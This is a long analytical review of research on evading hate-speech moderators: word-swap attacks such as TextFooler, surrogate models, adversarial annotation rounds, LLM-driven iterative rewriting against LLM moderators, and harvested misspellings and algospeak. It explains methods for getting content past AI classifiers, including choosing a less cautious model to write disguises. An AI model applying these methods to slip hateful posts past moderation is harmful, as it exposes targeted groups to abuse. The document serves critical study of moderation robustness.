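| TextBugger | 83.3% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| PWWS | 90.3% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| TextFooler | 97.4% | 99.1% | 91.7% |
| TextFooler, group names unchanged | 95.5% | 82.5% | 83.3% |
| Paraphrase | 93.9% | 92.0% | 91.5% |

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* puts the improvement at about 0.05, or five percentage points. This figure averages the differences without regard to direction, so it counts TextFooler's higher success rate on the newer model as an improvement. When direction is included, success rates fall by about four points on average, and by only 2.5 without the restricted version of TextFooler.

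Even the 13-point fall for restricted TextFooler may not be entirely due to the newer model. The TweetHate results provide a check, because both studies attacked the same model there. Unrestricted TextFooler succeeded on 97.5% of texts in both studies, but the restricted version's success rate fell from 95.2% to 91.7%. The replicators may therefore have implemented the restriction slightly differently.

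DeepWordBug was the least successful attack on the newer model, but it still got 71.1% of the original texts and 66.7% of the fresh ones past the model. The replicators read ten of its altered texts and judged eight as hateful as the originals. If that share holds for the rest, simple misspellings got a little over half of the hateful texts past the service without making them less hateful, but ten texts are too few to be confident of this.

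The comparison of the two models also assumes that a threshold of 0.37 is equally strict for both. OpenAI warns developers that policies based on its scores may need recalibrating as it upgrades the model. If the newer model gives higher hate scores to all posts, it will look more robust at 0.37 but also flag more harmless posts. A fairer test would first set each model's threshold so that both flag the same share of harmless posts, then run the attacks.

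The replicators tested a fixed version of the newer model, dated September 26, 2024. Customers were probably still using this two-year-old version, since OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still described it as the company's moderation model in June 2026. OpenAI's published evaluations date from the model's release and include no results on deliberately altered posts. Neither HateBench nor its replication attacked an LLM moderator that works from a site's written policy, so their success rates may not apply to one.

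### Time per post at one request a second

In the original study, TextFooler took an average of 38 seconds per text on Perspective, which means it was sending more than eight queries a second. The replicators stayed within the free limit of one request a second, a more realistic speed for an ordinary attacker. These are their averages for Perspective on the original texts:

| Attack | Queries per text | Time per text |
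|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 18 | 19 seconds |
| DeepWordBug | 120 | 2 minutes |
| TextBugger | 183 | 3 minutes |
| TextFooler | 322 | 5 minutes 21 seconds |
| TextFooler, group names unchanged | 450 | 7 minutes 29 seconds |
| PWWS | 511 | 8 minutes 19 seconds |

Five minutes per text is a short wait for someone who wants to publish a single insult, but it is slow for a campaign. An attacker with one access key could prepare about 270 texts a day with TextFooler, so preparing 15,000, the number that GPT-4chan's bots posted in a day, would take eight weeks. Several keys or a higher limit would make the work faster, but Google's Jigsaw unit, which runs Perspective, accepted requests for higher limits only until February 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

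### Preparing attacks on a surrogate

An attacker can avoid most of this waiting by training a surrogate model to imitate the service, a technique known as model stealing. The attacker submits a collection of texts to the service, records the labels it returns, and trains the surrogate on them. The attacker can then run TextFooler on the surrogate without limit and send only the finished text to the real service.

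In a direct attack, the service receives hundreds of versions of the same post, so its operator could stop the search by limiting queries or looking for near-identical texts. An attacker who uses a surrogate sends only one version of each post. Most of the queries come earlier, while the attacker is collecting verdicts to train the surrogate, and Shen and colleagues recommend that operators concentrate on detecting that stage.

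They trained two kinds of surrogate, BERT and RoBERTa (a version of BERT with improved training), on each moderator's verdicts on about 5,800 texts from their collection. In the table, agreement is the share of other texts from the collection that the surrogate and the moderator judged the same way. Transfer is the share of attacked texts that evaded the real moderator after TextFooler altered them to fool the surrogate. The OpenAI rows compare the older model in the original study with the newer one in the replication.

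| Surrogate and moderator | Agreement, original | Transfer, original | Agreement, replication | Transfer, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, Perspective | 95.5% | 47.1% | 94.6% | 40.3% |
| RoBERTa, OpenAI | 93.6% | 32.7% | 92.2% | 27.4% |
| RoBERTa, TweetHate | 95.5% | 49.6% | 94.3% | 59.7% |
| BERT, Perspective | 95.0% | 37.8% | 95.1% | 42.0% |
| BERT, OpenAI | 93.3% | 25.4% | 92.4% | 22.1% |
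| BERT, TweetHate | 93.3% | 20.8% | 92.2% | 20.2% |

High agreement doesn't guarantee high transfer, because the researchers measured agreement on ordinary texts, while TextFooler searches for unusual texts that the surrogate gets wrong and the real moderator may get right. The RoBERTa surrogate probably transferred so much better to TweetHate because TweetHate is itself a RoBERTa model. An attacker who doesn't know how a service works can't count on that advantage. Transfer also depends on chance in training. The replicators' RoBERTa surrogate did ten points better against TweetHate than the original one, even though the moderator and the attacked texts were the same.

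White-box access to the surrogate helped only a little. When Shen and colleagues used its gradients to guide TextFooler, transfer from RoBERTa to Perspective rose from 47.1% to 48.7%.

Shen and colleagues' surrogates may also have had an unrealistic advantage. The 120 attacked texts came from the same collection as the training texts, so unless the researchers removed them from the training set, the surrogate had already been trained on the moderator's decisions for about four in five of them. TextFooler also changed 18.9% of the words when it attacked the RoBERTa copy of Perspective, compared with 11.9% when it queried Perspective directly. The texts prepared on the surrogate may therefore have lost their hateful meaning more often, but the human checks covered only the direct attacks.

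### The claimed gain in efficiency

Shen and colleagues report that surrogates make the attack 13 to 21 times as efficient, measured by the time TextFooler needs to prepare one text. That time fell from 37.9 seconds to 2.8 on Perspective and from 60.8 seconds to 2.9 on OpenAI's service. The surrogate saved no time on TweetHate, which ran on the researchers' own computer. A text took 1.8 seconds with direct queries and 2.0 with the surrogate. The gains on the other two services thus come from not having to wait for a remote computer. The search itself was no shorter, and TextFooler sent Perspective's surrogate slightly more queries (354) than it had sent Perspective (329).

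The ratios also leave out the texts that fail on the real service. Dividing the time per text by the success rate reduces the gain to about sixfold on both services. The gain is much larger at one request a second, because direct attacks are then very slow. The replicators' figures for Perspective imply about 332 seconds per successful text with a direct attack and about 14 seconds with a RoBERTa surrogate, a 24-fold gain.

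These ratios exclude the work of making the surrogate. Collecting verdicts on 5,800 texts takes about as many queries as a direct TextFooler attack on 18 texts, or more than an hour and a half at one request a second. A surrogate would therefore save a lot of time for someone with a thousand posts to publish, but attacking the service directly would be faster for a single post. A rough surrogate needs far fewer queries, and one made with verdicts on only 100 texts still achieved 23.3% transfer to TweetHate.

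### Account sanctions, human review and harmless posts

Many platforms use private moderation systems, which outsiders can query only by posting. An attacker using TextFooler would have to post every version of a text from an account. Just ranking the words in a 50-word text, the median length in HateBench, would take about 50 posts, most of which would be blocked. A platform that suspends accounts after ten blocked posts would stop the attack at that stage. Neither study included such a penalty, so their success rates are for an attacker who can fail any number of times.

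Such penalties would affect the paraphrase attack least, because it needs the fewest queries. Shen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the successful paraphrases remained hateful, whereas the replicators judged 18 of 30 to be as hateful as the originals.

Human review could also catch some of the altered texts. TextFooler stops once the score falls below the threshold, so many of its texts probably end up only just below it. OpenAI advises developers not to block posts automatically based on its scores, and one use it suggests is sending posts to human moderators. A site that blocked posts scoring above 0.37 and reviewed those between 0.15 and 0.37 might stop many texts that the studies count as successes. An attacker who knew about the review range could aim for a lower score, but this would take more queries and probably more changes to the text.

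It is also unclear how well the results apply to posts that people write. The texts in the collection average 66 words, about three times the length of the tweets in Gröndahl and colleagues' tests, and a longer text gives TextFooler more words to replace. Before the attack, Perspective's macro-F1 was only 0.68 on comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, compared with 0.82 on the model-written texts. The attack success rate excludes hateful posts that a moderator already misses before the attack.

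The attacks altered only hateful texts, so the success rates don't show how many harmless posts a site would have to block to be this robust. The precision and recall that Shen and colleagues report for the whole collection imply that Perspective wrongly flagged about 22% of the harmless texts, OpenAI's service 19% and TweetHate 8%. Ordinary posts would cause fewer false alarms, because these texts all responded to prompts about identity groups and many contain swearing. A site that still found the false alarms unacceptable would raise its threshold. Attacks would then need to lower each post's score by less, so they would probably succeed more often than in the published tests.

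## Rewriting after each verdict, by people and by language models

TextFooler can only replace one word at a time, but a person whose post is blocked can rewrite the whole sentence. Researchers first studied this by paying people to write sentences that would fool a classifier. More recently, they have used language models to rewrite posts after each verdict.

### Four rounds of writing to fool a classifier

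In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had 20 annotators try to fool a RoBERTa classifier they had trained on about 469,000 entries from 11 public datasets. The annotators typed in hateful or harmless sentences and saw immediately whether the classifier got each one wrong. After about 10,000 entries, the researchers retrained the classifier on them and began another round with the new version. The four rounds ran from September 2020 to January 2021. Annotators earned £16 an hour, and the paper mentions no bonus for fooling the classifier.

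In the first round, the annotators relied on their own ideas. In the second, they worked from a list of known weaknesses, such as misspellings and rhetorical questions. In the last two, they looked for real hateful posts online and altered them. From the second round on, half of the entries were small edits that turned a hateful sentence into a harmless one or the reverse. Annotators wrote these edits without seeing the classifier's verdict.

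| Round | Entries the classifier got wrong | Hateful entries missed | Harmless entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

(The paper's text swaps the last two columns, but its table has them the right way round. Round 1 had 7,197 hateful and 3,960 harmless entries, and only this arrangement gives a total of 54.7%.)

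The overall error rate halved, but the share of hateful entries that got through stopped falling after round 2. All of the later improvement came from fewer false alarms. The annotators were improving too, so this doesn't mean that retraining failed. They had more practice and moved toward implicit hostility, which made up 15% of the hateful entries in round 2 and 29% in round 4. Over the last three rounds, the classifiers missed about 46% of implicit entries, compared with 18% of threats.

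These error rates are per attempt, so someone who kept trying would succeed more often. But the annotators had more freedom than most posters. If the classifier caught an insult about one group, they could write something unrelated about another, whereas a poster usually has a particular thing to say. The annotators also risked nothing by failing. Some wrote a template sentence and changed only the name of the group, partly to exploit a weakness as often as possible, until the researchers banned this.

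### Three more rounds with emoji

*HATEMOJI* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) started with a classifier trained on the data from all four rounds. Ten annotators, also paid £16 an hour, spent three weeks trying to fool it with sentences that contained at least one emoji. The error rate rose from about 28% to over 60%, higher than in the first round. Four rounds of retraining had evidently done little to prepare the classifier for disguises that used emoji, which were rare in its training data.

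One round of retraining, on fewer than 2,000 emoji entries, lowered the error rate by 24 percentage points. The next round lowered it by only one point, so the annotators still fooled the classifier with more than a third of their entries. F1 on emoji test entries rose from 0.49 to 0.77 after the first round and then stayed level.

It's hard to tell from a plateau like this whether the classifier has stopped learning or the annotators have improved along with it. Kirk and colleagues also warn that annotators can run out of ideas and start writing simple or unrealistic sentences. If the error rate fell for this reason, the classifier would look more robust than it is.

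### Why published rounds turn into static tests

The entries from one round largely reflect the mistakes of one classifier. Vidgen and colleagues held back a tenth of each round's entries as a test set. The classifier that annotators tried to fool in the first round had a macro-F1 of 0.45 on that round's test set, slightly worse than a coin toss. The next classifier, trained on the rest of that round's entries, scored 0.90 on the same test set but only 0.66 on the second round's, whose entries annotators had written to fool it.

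The classifier therefore performs very well on entries written to fool its predecessor but is mediocre on entries written to fool it. Memorising the annotators' habits can't fully explain the score of 0.90, because about half of the test entries came from people who had written none of the training entries. It seems the classifier had learned to handle the first round's tricks, and the annotators then had to find others.

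Once researchers publish the entries, nobody searches for new tricks to add. Later developers can train on the entries, and a good score then shows that a moderator handles what fooled a RoBERTa classifier in 2020. The classifier is now also studied in a fixed form. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* tests it, under the name LFTW, alongside other detectors.

Scores on HateCheck improved too, from 60% for the first classifier to about 95% for the last. Part of this gain may come from the second round's list of weaknesses, which Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge resembles HateCheck's tests.

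### How EvoHarmBench works

Repeating the annotators' work for every new moderator would be slow and expensive. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues at Alibaba, August 2026) uses language models to do the rewriting instead.

The researchers started with 5,002 Chinese posts that had escaped moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. A language model selected posts that showed signs of evasion, and five professional moderators then recorded what each post meant and how its author had disguised it. The posts cover advertising that steers users to outside contacts, gambling and fraud, pornography, spam, and abuse. The abuse category is the closest to hate speech, but it also includes swearing and personal insults.

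A program sorted the posts into 229 clusters of between 5 and 25 posts with similar content and disguises. For each cluster, the test keeps a strategy, which is a written instruction telling a language model how to rewrite every post in the cluster. The first strategy is general and asks only for a version that AI can't understand but a person can. Each of the 12 rounds then has these steps:

1. A rewriting model applies the current strategy to every post in the cluster.
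2. The moderator under test blocks or passes each rewrite and gives a short reason.
3. A comparison model sees the original and the rewrite side by side and rates from 1 to 5 how well a reader could still recover the harmful meaning.
4. A reflection model reads the verdicts, the moderator's reasons and the comparison model's comments, and writes a new strategy.

The score of a strategy on a cluster of n posts is

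score = (1/n) × Σ (b × c)

where b is 1 if the moderator passes the rewrite and 0 if it blocks it, and c is the rating converted to a scale from 0 to 1, or (rating − 1)/4. The test adopts a new strategy only if its score is strictly higher than the current one's.

Suppose a cluster contains four insults about cyclists. Under the current strategy, the moderator passes two rewrites, both rated 3, so the score is (0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.25. Under a new strategy, it passes three, rated 4, 3 and 2, so the score is (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25)/4 = 0.375. The new strategy replaces the current one because its score is higher.

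The published results use a simpler measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of all posts whose rewrite passes with a rating of at least 3. In the example, this rate is 50% under both strategies, because a rewrite rated 2 adds to the score but doesn't count as a success.

### Results for seven LLM moderators

Jian and colleagues tested seven general-purpose LLMs, giving each a policy of a few sentences for each category. For comparison, they also submitted the original posts. These are the shares that each model missed, counting only readable rewrites in the last two columns:

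| Moderator | Original posts | Rewritten posts | Rewritten abusive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% |

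The average miss rate rose from 38.4% to 80.3%, mostly in the early rounds. The starting rate was higher than one would expect for harmful posts in general, because every post in the collection had already got past a platform's moderation.

For hate speech, the average attack success rate of 62.5% for abuse is more relevant than the headline 80.3%. The averages for the other categories were 91.7% for pornography, 89.8% for gambling and fraud, 82.2% for advertising and 78.0% for spam. Abuse may be harder to disguise because readers still have to recognise the insult, while an advert works if they can recover the contact details. But the lower rate could mean that the moderators caught more of the abusive rewrites or that more of those rewrites lost their meaning. The paper also doesn't report how many of the original abusive posts the moderators missed, so it's unclear how much rewriting helped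 abuse get past them.

The paper lists its ten most vulnerable clusters. In one cluster of gambling adverts, the moderators missed none of the originals but 85.7% of the rewrites, so every moderator would have had a perfect score on a static test of the originals. The list can't come from the same results as the main table, though, because its highest figure for a pornography cluster is 88.0%, which is below the 91.7% average for all pornography clusters.

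### Rewrites submitted to a different moderator

An evader may have to practise on one model and post on a platform that uses another. To test how well this works, Jian and colleagues took 1,000 final rewrites prepared against each of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and submitted each set to the other two models. Between 48.7% and 55.4% succeeded, which the paper describes as 66% to 73% of the original success rate.

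That ratio overstates transfer, because these three moderators missed between 32% and 37% of the posts before anyone rewrote them. The transferred rewrites raised the miss rate by 14 to 21 percentage points, while rewrites tuned against the moderator itself raised it by 36 to 41 points. Less than half of the increase therefore carried over to a moderator that the strategies had not been tuned against.

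### The choice of rewriting model

In the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rewrote the posts, compared the versions and revised the strategies. The researchers chose it because it is less cautious about harmful content than the newest LLMs. They then tried two other models in its place, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator:

| Model behind the rewriting | All posts missed | Abusive posts missed |
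|---|---|---|
| None (original posts) | 37.1% | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 73.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.9% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.3% | 1.2% |

Rewriting with Qwen3-32B was barely more effective than posting the originals. Rewriting with GPT-5.5 was much less effective, because the model refused, returned a warning or wrote a harmless version in 79.5% of cases.

The 12.3% comes from a test that replaces every post with a rewrite, even if the moderator missed the original. A poster would rewrite only the blocked posts and leave the others up, so someone using GPT-5.5 would still succeed with at least 37.1% of these posts.

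The experiment seems to have changed the comparison model along with the rewriting model, so Qwen3-32B may have written weaker disguises or applied a stricter standard for whether they were readable. Using the same comparison model throughout would have separated these explanations. Either way, an evader can choose whichever model complies, so a test with a cautious rewriting model can make a moderator look much safer than it is.

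### Training on posts from a platform

Jian and colleagues also trained three small open models on 5,000 posts from a working moderation system, half of them harmful. The posts covered the same five categories. After training, the attack success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for Qwen3-4B, stayed about the same for Qwen3-8B (91.2% and 91.4%), and rose from 90.6% to 92.5% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. On abusive posts, the largest change was a fall from 98.3% to 94.4% for Qwen3-4B.

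The researchers conclude that training on static data does little against rewriting that responds to feedback. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how many of the original posts the models missed before and after training. If training didn't help on the originals either, the problem may be the training itself. For example, the models learned to answer only yes or no, while the test also requires a reason.

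As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published a rerun of the benchmark on newer models such as GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol's high HateCheck score can't substitute for a rerun, because nobody rewrote HateCheck's sentences in response to the model's verdicts.

### What the rewriter learns from the moderator

The reflection model reads the moderator's reason for each verdict, which gives it an advantage over posters, because platforms tell them much less. If the moderator's reason is that "root vegetables" is an insulting code for cyclists, the model's next strategy can avoid vegetables altogether. Jian and colleagues didn't run the test with verdicts alone, so nobody knows how much of the increase depends on the reasons.

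They also had no control for adaptation. The main comparison is between the original posts and the results after 12 rounds, which does not separate the effects of rewriting a post at all, trying many versions and learning from feedback. A useful control would apply the first strategy 12 times with random variation and keep the best result. If this also raised the miss rate to about 80%, learning from the verdicts would have added nothing.

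Each round submits every post in the cluster, about 22 on average, so 12 rounds require around 260 verdicts per cluster, similar to the number TextFooler needs for a single text. Someone with private access to the moderator and many similar posts to publish could easily get that many verdicts. If the evader had to test each rewrite by posting it, account suspensions could end the search early, as with TextFooler.

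### Strategies selected and scored on the same posts

Each cluster's reported success rate comes from the strategy that did best on that same cluster, so luck tends to inflate it. If a dozen strategies would each succeed with 70% of posts of a certain kind, and their results were independent, the best of them would score about 86% on 22 posts by chance. The real bias is probably smaller, because all the strategies are tried on the same posts and a post that is hard to disguise is hard for all of them.

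If someone wants to publish these particular posts, success with them is the right measure. But Jian and colleagues present the strategies as reusable, and testing that would require applying them to new posts of the same kind. The transfer experiment submits the same rewritten posts to other moderators, so it doesn't test whether the strategies are reusable.

In a separate check, they repeated the search three times on 20 clusters with three small models and got average success rates within about two percentage points of each other. The results are therefore repeatable, but every run could still have the same bias.

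### No harmless posts

All 5,002 posts are harmful, so a moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect score of 0%. Jian and colleagues acknowledge this and say the benchmark shouldn't serve as a balanced test of moderation.

The lack of harmless posts is a bigger problem than usual here because the policies given to the moderators are lenient. Under the abuse policy, the model must pass a post unless there is clear evidence of aggression. The researchers argue that leniency can't explain the increase in misses, because the originals and the rewrites were judged under the same policy. But that policy may help the rewrites more than the originals, because disguising a post removes evidence. A stricter policy might have caught many of the rewrites, though it is unknown how many harmless posts it would also have flagged.

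### Whether the rewrites keep their meaning

To check the comparison model's ratings, Jian and colleagues had two annotators and a supervisor judge whether 438 rewrites still conveyed the original harmful meaning. Moderators had passed all of these rewrites, some of which were written against the small models.

| Comparison model's rating | People said harmful | People said not harmful |
|---|---|---|
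| 3 or more | 228 | 44 |
| Below 3 | 128 | 38 |

The rating agreed with people in 266 of the 438 cases, or 60.7%. Calling every rewrite harmful would have agreed with them in 81.3%. The rating hardly distinguishes the two groups, since people judged 83.8% of the higher-rated rewrites harmful and 77.1% of the lower-rated ones. (The counts also contain a mistake somewhere. The researchers sampled 260 rewrites with a rating of 3 or more, but the table has 272.)

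The researchers reply that their success rate is a conservative lower bound, because it leaves out the many lower-rated rewrites that people still found harmful. But it also includes rewrites that people did not find harmful, so the balance depends on how many rewrites passed the moderators in total. If p is that share, and the percentages from the check hold for the seven LLMs, then

share that really evades = 0.803 × 0.838 + (p − 0.803) × 0.771

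This gives about 67% if no lower-rated rewrites passed and 82% if every rewrite passed. For 80.3% to be a lower bound, about 97% of all rewrites must have passed, and the paper doesn't report how many did. Even 67% is far above the 38.4% for the original posts, so the main finding still holds, though the size of the increase is uncertain.

A more serious doubt is whether readers on a platform, who see only the rewrite, would understand it. Under the first strategy, a person who has seen the original should be able to connect the rewrite to it, and the comparison model is given both versions. For adverts, the scoring guide allows a rating of 3 even if recovering the contact details takes a lot of reasoning. Someone who knows that the original was "All cyclists are turnips" can easily connect it to a story about muddy roots on two wheels, but someone scrolling past the story may not.

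Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms*, measured understanding more directly. One scenario, which extends work from *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation* (2024), has two language models try to arrange an illegal pet sale while a third stops the conversation if it detects a violation. The first two revise their wording after each failure. When they complete a conversation, the researchers check how accurately each understood the other. Over successive rounds, the conversations lasted longer before the third model stopped them, and the first two conveyed information more accurately.

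The simulation isn't about hate speech, and two copies of a language model may understand each other better than strangers on a platform would. Cai and colleagues also had 40 people assess the dialogues and strategies. In a similar check for hate speech, researchers would show each rewrite, without the original, to people who know the community it was written for, and ask them what it means.

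## Evasive wording collected from platforms

A language model wrote EvoHarmBench's disguises, and people may not write like that. Researchers can instead collect wording people have already used. On our imaginary platform, they could find out whether users who dislike cyclists write "turnipz", "tunrips" or "kettles", and roughly how often. But those users meant to hide what they wrote, and every search method finds some kinds of disguise more easily than others.

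### Five ways to search, and what each one misses

The simplest method is to match words by sound. Given "turnips", a program searches for strings pronounced in much the same way and finds "turnipz", but it will never find a substitute that sounds different, such as "kettles". It also collects ordinary typing errors, because it cannot distinguish them from deliberate misspellings.

A program can find "kettles" by comparing contexts instead. It uses embeddings, which are vectors that reflect the words that usually surround each word. If people write "kettles should stay off the road" on a forum where they used to write "turnips should stay off the road", the embeddings for "kettles" and "turnips" will be close together. This method needs many examples of a word, so it misses codes that only a few people use. It can also return words like "motorists", which appear in similar sentences but aren't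 insults.

With user reports, researchers don't have to guess what wording posters use. Jian and colleagues used reported posts as the starting point for EvoHarmBench. But a post gets reported only if someone sees it, understands it and objects to it, so reports over-represent disguises that outsiders can see through.

Interviews can reveal why people change their wording, which posts rarely do. But people who post hate have little reason to talk to researchers. The people interviewed for HateCheck worked against online hate, so they could describe only the evasive wording they had noticed.

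Finally, experts can compile a glossary of coded terms and their meanings, and researchers can search for those terms. This is often the only way to find a code that refers to an old conspiracy theory or an obscure book. But it misses codes the experts hadn't heard of when they wrote the glossary.

The evasive wording researchers find also depends on which accounts they search. UC Irvine's *Kopstein study maps link between explicit and implicit antisemitic content* (2025) describes a study of two banned Reddit forums popular with followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory. A small fraction of members posted openly antisemitic content, but more than a third posted implicit antisemitism. Collecting posts only from the openly antisemitic accounts would have missed most of the members who posted the implicit kind.

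### Misspellings harvested by sound

Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, used sound matching to build ANTHRO, a program that collects people's misspellings and then attacks classifiers with them. They searched 18.3 million texts from nine datasets, chosen because they included offensive language. About 70% of the texts were hateful comments from news sites.

ANTHRO adapts Soundex, an old method of indexing surnames by sound. In the setting used for the attacks, it keeps a word's first two letters, drops any later vowels and replaces each remaining consonant with a digit. Similar-sounding consonants, such as "s" and "z", share a digit, so "turnips" and "turnipz" both become TU6512. ANTHRO also treats some symbols as the letters they resemble, such as "@" for "a". To avoid matching unrelated words, it accepts only spellings within a set number of single-character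 edits of the original. The limit in the attacks was one edit.

These rules determine which misspellings the program can find. "Tunrips" becomes TU5612, a different code from that of "turnips", so ANTHRO would not list it as a version of that word no matter how many people wrote it. ANTHRO's collection therefore can't show how often people swap consonants.

The program extracted more than 600,000 spellings, mostly of words that aren't abusive. People stretch words ("diiirty"), split them with hyphens ("de-pres-sion") and use capitals to reveal a second word ("democRATs"), habits that earlier attack programs didn't imitate. Many of these spellings are for emphasis or humour and would exist without moderation.

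To compare human and machine misspellings, Le and colleagues had several programs generate every misspelling they could for a list of offensive words, then checked how many of those misspellings people had used. The Reddit column covers five common swear words and counts only spellings used by at least 50 commenters. The news column covers more than 3,000 offensive words.

| Program | Spellings in use on Reddit | Spellings found in 34 million news comments |
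|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% (16,000 of 29,000) |
| TextBugger | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% (11,000 of 152,000) |
| DeepWordBug | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% (51 of 19,000) |

Le and colleagues conclude that TextBugger's misspellings look unnatural. The percentages support this, but the counts are closer. TextBugger produced 11,000 spellings that appear in the 34 million news comments, compared with ANTHRO's 16,000, and far more that don't. A tester could therefore get many realistic misspellings from TextBugger by keeping only those found in real comments. ANTHRO's spellings were all taken from people's writing, yet 44% were absent from the news comments, so many real misspellings must be rare or specific to one site.

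The attack works like TextBugger's, except that it picks replacements from the harvested spellings. These are the success rates on a hate speech dataset, counting only posts that the classifier originally got right:

| Classifier | TextBugger | ANTHRO | TextBugger after clean-up | ANTHRO after clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94% | 82% | 64% | 64% |
| RoBERTa | 87% | 93% | 57% | 91% |

The clean-up removed accents, converted look-alike characters to ordinary letters and ran a spelling corrector. On RoBERTa, it was much less effective against ANTHRO's attack than against TextBugger's, probably because spelling correctors are designed for the typing errors that TextBugger imitates. But on BERT, the two attacks were equally effective after the clean-up. The version of BERT tested ignores capitalization, so the capitals in "democRATs" did not disguise the word.

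The paper's headline success rates of 83% on BERT and 91% on RoBERTa are for a combined attack that could choose from both ANTHRO's and TextBugger's spellings. People who compared texts altered by each program alone said that ANTHRO's kept the meaning better, but their comparison doesn't show what share of ANTHRO's texts were still hateful.

Le and colleagues tested Perspective API on 200 toxic comments, of which it caught 95%. When they replaced a random quarter of the words with human misspellings, it caught 90%, and when they replaced half, it caught 82%. When they used the combined attack to search for the best spellings, it caught only 12%. (The paper calls these figures precision, but precision can't fall below 100% on a set with no harmless comments, so they are probably the share caught.) Most of the drop in detection therefore came from the search. A poster who can't see Perspective's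 scores is closer to the random case, although a sensible one would disguise the insult first.

*NoisyHate* (2023) uses human misspellings to benchmark content moderation models. In the later version, Ye, Le and Lee (2025) report that people both wrote and checked the misspellings, which differ in character from those in earlier, machine-made datasets.

A test set of real misspellings doesn't necessarily show how common they are. Guo and colleagues, for example, collected Chinese comments that the posters themselves had disguised. But the researchers chose only disguised comments, and chose them so that half were offensive, so the collection can't show how often disguised or offensive comments occur on the platform.

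### Algospeak and harmless posts

Some people who disguise words are not breaking any rule. Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, use "algospeak" for deliberately shortening, misspelling or replacing words in online posts. The table gives one well-known example of each main type. The last column shows what else a platform would block if it added the disguised form to a word filter.

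| Type | Example | Other posts a filter would block |
|---|---|---|
| Respelling | "auti$m" for "autism" | Almost none |
| Sound-alike | "seggs" for "sex" | Almost none |
| Emoji | A corn cob for "porn" | Recipes and farming |
| Substitute word | "panini" for "pandemic" | Sandwiches |

All four words, in their normal spelling, can also appear in posts that break no rule, such as health advice or a joke about lockdown. Even if a filter decodes "auti$m" correctly, removing a video about living with autism would still be a mistake.

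According to *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026), algospeak users want to be understood by as many people as possible while keeping the chance of detection low. The paper calls the point where these aims conflict "Majority Understandable Modulation". Beyond it, further changes still help a post evade detection, but most readers begin to lose its meaning. An evader with a small audience that knows the code can go further. "Too many kettles in town" would mean nothing to most readers, but members of the forum that invented the code would understand it.

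Steen, Yurechko and Klug interviewed 19 TikTok creators in June and July 2022 to find out why people use algospeak. They first compiled 70 examples from news articles and social media, then searched TikTok for each one and messaged 198 creators whose videos used them. The 19 who took part made videos about subjects such as sex education, LGBTQ+ life, race, books and comedy, and had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers.

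Most of the creators had worked out TikTok's supposed rules by trial and error or by watching others, and they didn't always agree on them. Some believed that abortion was a restricted subject and disguised the word. Another, who had discussed abortion rights openly, was surprised that anyone thought this was necessary. Others described real removals. For instance, TikTok flagged an educational video about sexual assault as harassment after its creator wrote the word "harassment" in it.

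Creators also adapted to what they saw as TikTok's responses. Many thought its software gradually learned to detect popular disguises, and some had found new words such as "unalive", for killing or suicide, more effective than respellings. One creator said that TikTok had suppressed a video about LGBTQ+ issues ten times and showed it widely only on the eleventh attempt, after the creator had used a lot of algospeak. In a test that allowed only two or three attempts, moderation would have appeared to stop this creator.

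These accounts are good evidence of how people behave but weak evidence of how TikTok's moderation works. A creator whose video gets no views can't tell whether a filter demoted it or viewers found it dull. Getting more views after changing a word doesn't prove that a filter was the cause.

EFF, an American digital rights group, attributes algospeak partly to such folk theories, which flourish because platforms keep their moderation methods secret. It describes a European project, Tracking Exposed, that asked users to install browser plug-ins so that it could measure what platforms promoted and demoted. Such data could show which of the rules creators believe in actually exist.

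The anthropologist Kendra Calhoun calls the creative wording people adopt to get past algorithms "linguistic self-censorship". In an interview with Diana Yates of the University of Illinois, she said that TikTok's practices disproportionately affect users who are already marginalised. Blocking every known variant would probably add to this burden. Suppose 1,000 posts contain "unalive": 950 are about grief, news or suicide prevention, and 50 encourage someone to die. Blocking the word would catch all 50, but only 5% of the blocked posts would break the rule.

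The interviews can't show how often people use algospeak for hate, because the researchers left out videos showing extremism or violence to protect themselves and possible participants. They do show that a disguised spelling isn't enough reason to label a post a violation. A test set that labels every algospeak post a violation rewards moderators for removing legitimate speech. Testers should keep the legitimate posts in the set and label them harmless, so that moderators lose marks for removing them.

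### Ordinary words with a coded meaning

Some hateful posts contain no unusual spelling. A dog whistle is an expression that sounds innocent to most people but has a second, often hostile meaning for a particular audience. "Soy", for example, usually refers to a bean, but some people use it to mock liberal men as weak. A moderator can't detect this use by restoring normal spelling and has to decide what the writer meant.

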